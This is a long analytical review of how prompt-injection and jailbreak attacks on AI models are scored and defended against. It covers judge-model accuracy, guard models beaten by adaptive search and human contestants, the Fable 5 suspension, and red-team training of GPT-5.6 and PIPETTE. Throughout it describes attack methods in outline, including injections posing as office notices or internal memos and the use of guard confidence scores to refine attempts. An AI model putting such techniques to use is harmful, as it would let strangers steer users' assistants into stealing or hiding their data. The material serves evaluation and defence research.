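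A high attributed rate doesn't mean the guard was necessary, because the target might have refused the blocked attacks anyway. The target's undelivered replies help show whether it would have. Suppose the mail assistant faces 30 attacks. The guard blocks 10, the assistant refuses 15, and 5 succeed. The defence rate is 25/30, or 83%, and the attributed rate is 10/30, or 33%. If the undelivered replies show that only 2 of the 10 blocked attacks would have worked, the guard prevented 2 thefts. The guard may also have blocked harmless mail, which neither rate measures.

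These scoring methods are more useful than ACEA's results, which come from a small platform study. Shen and colleagues can't tell from their run files which model acted as judge, and they had to infer the target models from request logs. When a guard rewrites an attack, the target answers only the rewritten version, so ACEA doesn't show what the original would have done. Shen and colleagues also warn that scoring replies that nobody received may overstate an attack's danger in real use.

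### Programmed checks can be wrong

A programmed check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but that verdict can be wrong. In one of GPT-Red's exercises, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though few people would call that a successful attack. If training used this verdict, the defender would lose reward for a reasonable answer and might learn to avoid replying in Chinese.

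Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules of this kind. They collected a set of these attacks as one of their tests of GPT-5.6, so a model's score on that set partly reflects how well it handles quirks in the checker.

Another attack asked for structured data with so many nested levels that the defender was likely to mismatch its brackets. A programmed check would correctly record mismatched brackets as a broken rule, since the developer had required valid output. But the attack exploits the defender's poor counting and leaks nothing, so a success rate that combines it with attacks that steal PINs is hard to interpret.

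OpenAI's pipeline also checks whether each attack is valid, using code for requirements such as length and language models for those that depend on meaning. These checks stop the attacker from changing things a real outsider couldn't change, but they don't fix an ambiguous rule. A request for a reply in Chinese would still pass, because any user could make it. The developer has to rewrite the rule or have someone review the attacks judged successful.

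Human review corrected one of OpenAI's results. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on the human-written injections from the 2025 competition, the grading recorded one success. A person inspected it and found that the grade was wrong, so the team reports 100% resistance. But reviewing only the recorded successes can only lower an attack success rate, so a fair review also samples the recorded failures.

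AgentDojo's programmed checks sometimes failed too. Nasr and colleagues used them in a public red-teaming competition and had human reviewers rule on participants' appeals. The project also used two definitions of success, so the same attempts could produce two different success rates even if every check worked correctly. Participants won only if the assistant completed both the attacker's task and the user's, but an attack needed only to achieve the attacker's task to count as a success in the paper's main results.

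### How well judge models agree with people

Researchers adopted judge models because they had to score large numbers of open-ended replies. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) offered a shared set of harmful requests and a judge trained to score the replies. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) has a judge that scores each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1. Developers usually tested such judges on fixed sets of replies and found that the judges agreed closely with human raters.

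Recent judges can still do very well on clear cases. The 2026 paper *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* compares GPT-4 with the majority view of three people on 100 replies and reports 96% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The three people also agreed almost perfectly with one another, which suggests that the sample contained few difficult replies.

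Human annotators disagreed more in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026). The two annotators agreed with each other on only 76.0% of 288 replies, while the judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with them on 82.3% and 81.2%. For about a quarter of the replies, then, there was no agreed human label to compare with the judge's.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 279 conversations labelled by two cybersecurity PhD students. GPT-OSS-20B achieved an F1 score of 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. The judge also guides the attacker during the attack, so a poor one would both weaken the attacks and misreport their success. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart on the same target models, a difference that could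 exceed the effect of the defence under test.

Model judges are also more reliable on some questions than others. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, they agreed strongly with people on concrete questions, such as which files an agent had read. They were less reliable on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that judges were reliable on openly harmful replies but less so on some others, including persuasive misinformation. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 as their judge even though Qwen2.5 agreed slightly better with people, because several target models were also from the Qwen family and they wanted an independent judge.

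*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, used the StrongREJECT judge to pick out replies that looked harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. The human labelers considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. Even that count was generous to the attacker, since it included replies in which the model tried to comply but gave instructions that wouldn't have worked.

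The team then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The error rate of nearly half applies only to replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The sample left out those it had passed as safe, including obvious refusals that almost any judge would recognise. The four judges were also older, specialised models, so newer general-purpose models may do better. The result still matters for reported success rates, because an attack counts as successful only when a judge flags the reply.

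### How attackers benefit from a judge's mistakes

The more attempts an attacker makes, the more chances the judge has to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. If a judge flags 0.1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, 10,000 harmless replies are practically certain to produce at least one false alarm. One attack in the study, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request and selects a reply that a judge considers harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the tested attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

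The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. If the reported success rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request. At 25% precision, one flagged reply has a 25% chance of being harmful, while ten independent ones have about a 94% chance of including at least one that is. Replies to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the actual chance would be lower.

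Judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't solve the problem. On some types of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. On replies that three judges had all misjudged, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

Some attacks use the judge's score to improve their prompts, so the prompts may end up fooling the judge without getting more harmful replies from the target. An attacker can also manipulate the judge deliberately. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges were open to manipulation both when scoring one reply and when comparing two. Their resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters are themselves machine-learning models, with the usual weaknesses.

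The same team still found a model's scores useful for guiding its search attack. A critic model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no doesn't show which failed attempt came closest. People verified the attacks the search produced, so a critic's mistake would waste some attempts but wouldn't necessarily lead to a false result.

### Choosing an arbiter

The evidence supports using code to judge an attack wherever the tester can define success as an event that code can observe, such as the leak of a canary secret from the mail assistant's files. The checking program also needs to be tested on known successes, known failures and harmless oddities like a reply in another language.

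When a programmed check can't determine whether an attack succeeded, a judge model should answer the narrowest possible questions. The developer should measure the judge's accuracy on replies from the same attacks and target models it will be used on, since accuracy on ordinary harmful text may not predict accuracy on those replies. If a judge supplied the reward in training, a different evaluator should measure the result.

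People should then check samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies as harmful, and reviewers find that 40 of the 100 are. They also read 90 of the 900 unflagged replies and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests about 20 among all 900. The estimated success rate is (40 + 20) / 1,000, or 6%, compared with the judge's 10%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two missed cases, but it corrects for both false alarms and missed attacks.

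People will still need to judge some cases. A chemist may have to decide whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and a reviewer may have to read a long log to tell whether an agent stayed within its instructions. Persuasive misinformation and rules with two reasonable readings also call for human judgement. If qualified reviewers disagree about many of these cases, the developer should report how often they disagree and give a range for the attack success rate.

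## Whether guard models withstand attackers who adapt

Even when an arbiter scores every attack correctly, the result depends on how hard the attackers tried. Nasr and colleagues showed how much this matters by running adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, four of them guard models. They presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

### Twelve defences in four groups

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the target model on examples of attacks. The four guard models are Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

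Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

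Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In each, the attacker proposes text, scores how close it came to the goal, and develops new attempts from the best ones. Gradient attacks use the target's internal calculations to choose each change. Reinforcement-learning attacks train an attacker model based on its results. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite promising attempts from a growing pool. In the fourth family, people write the attacks.

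The team attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, mostly on the benchmark its developers had used. The figures therefore show whether someone can break a defence, but not how the twelve compare with each other.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones, so a developer's own adaptive test may be too weak.

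The other eight defences were tested against the search attack on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's own fixed attack template. The target model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except Meta SecAlign.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
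|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Guard | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Guard | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Guard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

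Meta SecAlign is a separate model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. Its developers reported the 2%, while Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the fixed template. They describe the search results for Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor as above 90%, although two of the three are rounded to 90% in their detailed figures.

The two success columns differ in the number of tries as well as in adaptation. The fixed attack uses one template, while the search could make up to 800 tries in each case, so some of the increase comes from trying more often. But successful searches rarely needed close to 800. Half of them succeeded within 13 tries when Gemini had no defence, and within 21 to 46 tries when it had a guard. The guards therefore made the attacker try about two or three times as often, which matters little if the attack is automated.

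The choice of target model made a larger difference than most of the guards. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time when that model had no defence. The search had a similar success rate, 71%, against Gemini with PIGuard, but that combination completed only 39% of users' tasks, compared with 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Adding PIGuard to GPT-5 Mini reduced the search's success rate to 49%, while adding Prompt Guard left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more compute would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

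Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks were bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen test cases. This supports the case for deterministic code, although the researchers add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

### What the human attackers achieved

The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place.

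The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled people still find attacks that automated tools miss, so a developer who tests a guard only with automated tools will probably overestimate how well it works.

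The contest results also include the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defence. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with Prompt Guard. A guard that only blocks text can't make an attack easier, so the people who attacked the guarded and unguarded models probably differed in skill or effort, which makes the MELON figure uncertain too.

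Earlier that year, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with a more powerful attacker, who had full access to the agent and the defence. Attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight agent defences tested, three of which were detectors. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

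The agents in that study ran on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than current products, and few real attackers have full access. Nasr and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed without access to internal calculations. Their search attack on Protect AI's detector used only outputs and the detector's confidence score, and it succeeded 90% of the time.

### Why guards miss adapted attacks

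A guard model learns from examples of harmful and harmless text, and it makes mistakes on text unlike those examples. An adaptive attacker searches for these mistakes, so even a guard that classifies nearly all text correctly can fail. The attacker has to find text that the guard passes and the target model follows. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers learnt years ago how to fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time.

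Feedback from the guard makes it easier to find an attack that gets through. In the tests, the attacker received the guard's confidence score, which shows whether a blocked attempt came closer to passing than the one before. Developers should therefore keep these scores private, although this only slows an attacker who can practise on a copy of the guard.

A second difficulty is specific to injections. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and didn't try to cancel the user's instructions. They resembled the notices and small requests in ordinary office email, and a guard that reads only the email can't compare them with what the user wanted.

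A stricter threshold would also block real notices and requests. Gemini's task completion rate fell from 74% to 39% with Protect AI's detector or PIGuard in place. The detector mistook some of the secrets in the test data for attacks and removed them. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stricter guards would still resist attacks if developers set them to an acceptable false positive rate.

These results apply most directly to small detectors that examine incoming text. Three of the four guards are of that type, and the fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary, so outsiders don't know its design. Nasr and colleagues didn't test a guard that compares the agent's reasoning with the user's goal, as LlamaFirewall's second guard does, or one that reads a whole exchange, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. The extra context should help such guards judge requests that look ordinary, but they are still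 learned models, and an attacker can look for their mistakes too.

### What repeated tries add

An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of getting past the guard and steering the mail assistant. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for 10 emails, 63% for 100, and 99% for 500.

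Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers can improve their chances by learning from failures, but they gain nothing by resending the same email to a guard that always gives it the same verdict. The 1% may also be an average over attacks with very different success rates. If one kind of attack in a hundred always works and the others never do, an attacker is certain to succeed by trying all 100 kinds but will never succeed by repeating one that fails.

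In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so repetition alone could explain much of the increase, and the attackers' ability to adapt may have added less than the comparison suggests.

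The benchmark also shows how an average can hide a weak spot. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The 60% figure comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 36–80%, but even the low end is far above Opus's average. An attacker who finds such a scenario will keep returning to it. The choice of attacker also mattered, with three attacker models together finding up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

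*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 models in a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The participants placed injections in material such as emails, web pages and code files. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, an assistant that was supposed to look for urgent mail marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

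Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't run out of working attacks as the contest went on.

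Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the mail assistant would have to guess both. But a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, so an expert's rate may be well above the average. The contest tested models without guards, and a guard would presumably have lowered the rates.

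An attacker can also send the same injection to many people. If 10,000 people receive an email and each person's assistant has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 100, even if the outcomes aren't independent. An attacker who will take files from any victim can therefore profit from an injection that fails 99% of the time.

### How much the defenders' replies cover

Nasr and colleagues consider guards useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that the benefit depends on the guard. Against the fixed prompt-injection template, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely changed it. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also stopped the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do.

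A stronger reply is that breaking the best-protected systems now takes much longer. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tries to jailbreak new models and helps companies fix the flaws it finds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours for the second. Davies attributes such gains mainly to deliberate investment, including in separate classifiers, and much less to general improvements in capability.

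*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's first contest in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says that models have become substantially more robust since then, and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. His company sells red-team testing, but his account agrees with Davies's measurements.

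The extra time applies only to some subjects. With one model, Davies needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful content. His team had also broken every model it tested. Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to spend those hours, because once that person publishes it, others can copy it until the developer responds.

These hours are hard to apply to injections. A guard against biological misuse can concentrate on one subject that few ordinary users ask about, but an injection may concern any email, file or payment. The figures on injections are also measured in attempts rather than hours of expert work. Better evidence may come from Gray Swan's new contest, which offers $300,000 for indirect injections and releases new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026.

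### Watching for patterns across requests

Defenders can also make repeated tries harder. A company can investigate or close an account that repeatedly triggers its guard. Suppose it closes an account after five blocked tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 5% chance with each account and needs 20 accounts to make 100 tries.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post, reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against guards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute concluded that improving the guards may not be enough, because a guard that judges one interaction at a time misses the pattern of an attack in progress. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

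UK AISI ran its attack from accounts exempt from bans, and it says the repeated alarms would probably have gotten an ordinary account closed. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. The result shows that a determined expert team can defeat a strong guard, but someone with less skill and an ordinary account would find it much harder.

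Monitoring also burdens customers. Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model, and it acknowledges that it loses business as a result.

Account bans offer much less protection for the mail assistant because the stranger who sends the email doesn't need an account with the company that runs the assistant. The alarm goes off in the user's account, and closing that account would punish the victim. The company could look for similar emails across many users' inboxes, which might reveal a mass mailing after the first few alarms but wouldn't reveal a single email written for one person.

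An attacker who plans to send an injection by email may want to test it first. If they open an account on the same assistant to do so, the company has a chance to notice them. If the guard's weights are public, as Prompt Guard's are, they can instead test against a copy on their own computer and send only the finished email. They would still have to guess how the target model behaves and what the user has asked it to do. Monitoring across requests is therefore a good defence against jailbreaks, but against targeted injections it mainly limits the attacker's chances to test.

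### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order took two models out of use after a report of one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong guards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security.

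On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to record the moment, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

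According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had described only a possible jailbreak, without written evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order came after the government learnt of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

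Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She thought the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk from the technique (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison, she said the researchers' requests were ordinary defensive work, and that blocking such work would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A guard has the same trouble here as with office email, because repairing a flaw and preparing to exploit it can begin with the same request.

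Most of the public account comes from Anthropic and Moussouris, an expert it approached, who said she was not being paid. The government's explanation is brief. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

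### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence rested on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Its statement of 12 June called the finding narrow and non-universal, and argued that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The later post divided jailbreaks into three classes:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the guard but reaches only requests that are unlikely to do harm.
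- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviours with one method.

The first class exists because Anthropic deliberately sets its guards to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker can get slightly past the guard and still be inside the margin. Anthropic placed the jailbreaks reported by 30 June in this class and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

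The distinction makes sense for harms that require many steps, as it did for the chemical weapons questions in Anthropic's earlier tests. It is less reassuring where one answer is enough to cause harm. Anthropic recognised this in a draft severity scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Reviewers can raise the level for a single severe output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, even if it works on many tasks. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon finding would score at or near 0.

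Whether an attack works broadly matters even less for prompt injections, because a thief who wants one person's tax return needs only one email to work once on that person's assistant.

To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, as in a static test, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block an attacker who changed the technique in response. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too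 restrictive.

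## Whether hardening against generated attacks carries over to new ones

A developer who hardens a target model against a red model's attacks knows in advance what to train it on, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, and the next attacker may do something else. "The model is now robust" can therefore mean any of four things. For the mail assistant, they are:

- it resists the malicious emails it trained on
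- it resists stronger emails from the same red model
- it resists that red model on new tasks, such as fixing code, where the injection is in a file
- it resists a different attacker, such as a person or a red model that had no part in its training.

A model can resist attacks from the red model it was trained against and still fail against an unfamiliar attacker, which is the kind the mail assistant has to face. Testing with a different attacker is much more demanding if that attacker can adapt.

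### GPT-5.6 against its own red model

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs software tools.

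In another test, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in scenarios from the 2025 public competition, and practised on the defender with its usual tool. The team also replayed attacks that people wrote in that competition. For direct injection, the team used five sets of new attacks from GPT-Red and one set from Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Result for GPT-5.6 |
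|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | Stronger attacks from the same red model | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% across this test and the next |
| Datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | New tasks, same red model | As above |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition's scenarios | New tasks, with the same red model adapting | Attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
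| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A known class of attack from the same red model | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Different attackers, who couldn't adapt | Resisted 100% |

The first two results show that some of the training carried over, but attacks still succeeded between 11% and nearly 50% of the time. Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had worked before, so ordinary attempts would presumably succeed less often. They also note that errors and ambiguities in the grading can keep any model from a perfect score. Dividing attacks by strength doesn't ensure that the two halves use different techniques, so GPT-5.6 may have faced stronger versions of techniques it had already been trained against.

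The success rate of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so GPT-Red's chance of succeeding at least once in many tries is higher. But the test left out the guards and other protections around the model, and Wallace and colleagues say this makes the rate higher than a real attacker would achieve.

The most striking result, the rise from 5.2% to 95.9%, is for a class of attack that GPT-Red discovered and that OpenAI could therefore include in training. It shows that OpenAI largely fixed a known weakness. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

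A smaller experiment better isolates the attacker's effect. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of one small model, each against one of three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could practise on the defender, and one that was learning. The copy that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections it hadn't seen in training. But most of the direct-injection tests use attacks from GPT-Red, which learned in the same way, so they probably favour that copy.

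Only the human attacks clearly came from a different attacker. They date from 2025 and targeted older models, so the perfect score is a good result on a static test. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

### A different attacker

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports less favourable results for some earlier models. Its attacker, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, developed indirect injections against GPT-5.1. The same attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time against GPT-5.2, 35.9% against GPT-5.4 and 60.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

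OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2 and its successors on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. An unfamiliar attacker still succeeded in more than a third of cases, even with attacks prepared for another model. The attacker had settled on a few templates that imitated authoritative institutional texts, such as software documentation, compliance policies and internal memos.

These tests date from May 2026, before GPT-5.6 and the full version of GPT-Red, so they don't contradict OpenAI's later results. But they show why a low attack success rate for a developer's own red model can't replace testing with someone else's.

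### When the more successful attacker made worse training data

Developers often assume a red model that breaks more tasks will produce better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested this assumption with two published methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both train a red model with reinforcement learning and reward it whenever an injection works.

The team ran each method against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection, and did the same with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

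The trained models were tested against three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a conversation. TAP is adaptive and builds a tree of rewritten attacks, dropping the weak branches. The third, also adaptive, is the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used on AgentDojo. The two adaptive attacks had about 250 tries per case. The test cases came from AgentDojo and the training cases from AgentDyn, so the experiment tests new tasks and different attackers together.

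The table shows the number of test cases, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column gives results for the red model that He and colleagues designed. "Worked examples" means the model learned to copy recorded examples of safe behaviour.

| Target model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
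|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, worked examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worked examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the difference between 19 and 11 is large. Even that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. On Llama, PISmith and RL-Hammer had broken similar numbers of practice cases, so those rows are a poor test of whether a more successful red model helps. PISmith's much higher success rate on Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit to the defender.

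The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* therefore calls the experiment a stress test on known weak spots. The counts don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task.

The worked examples also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks, which the table doesn't show. After training on RL-Hammer's attacks in this way, Llama completed only 15% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, down from 40% before.

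### Repeated techniques and a reward for new ones

He and colleagues think the red models kept generating similar attacks, as Perez and colleagues' red model had done. For example, if the mail assistant obeys an email claiming that the user's task is already finished, a red model can use that trick to attack hundreds of tasks successfully, producing thousands of injections that all train the defender against the same trick.

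Both methods are meant to encourage varied attacks, but they measure variety by wording. PISmith rewards less predictable text, then reduces that reward once its attacks start succeeding. RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from one another, but its developers found that the red model earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To compare techniques instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. An algorithm then reduced these descriptions to 32 basic techniques, which could be combined to describe an attack. Another model graded how completely the known techniques explained each new injection, from 0 to 1, so a reworded old attack should score near 1 and an attack with a new technique near 0.

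They used this score to check whether each red model's collection explained ChatInject's attacks better as training went on. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two of nine measurements. Both kept collecting successful injections, but the additions covered little more of what ChatInject does.

PIPETTE's red model earns an extra reward for new techniques:

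bonus = s × (1 − e)

Here s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and e is the share of the injection that known techniques explain. A working email with e = 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with e = 0.2 earns 0.8. Gibberish earns nothing, even if it is new, because it doesn't work. The pipeline updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the red model can't collect the bonus again by returning to a technique it had dropped.

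With this bonus, the score on ChatInject's attacks rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Training on the resulting data also produced the most resistant defender in every row of the table. These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't prove that variety caused the improvement, because PIPETTE's red model also collected the most injections and the three methods sampled attacks differently. The team hasn't checked the grading model against human judgement and doesn't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

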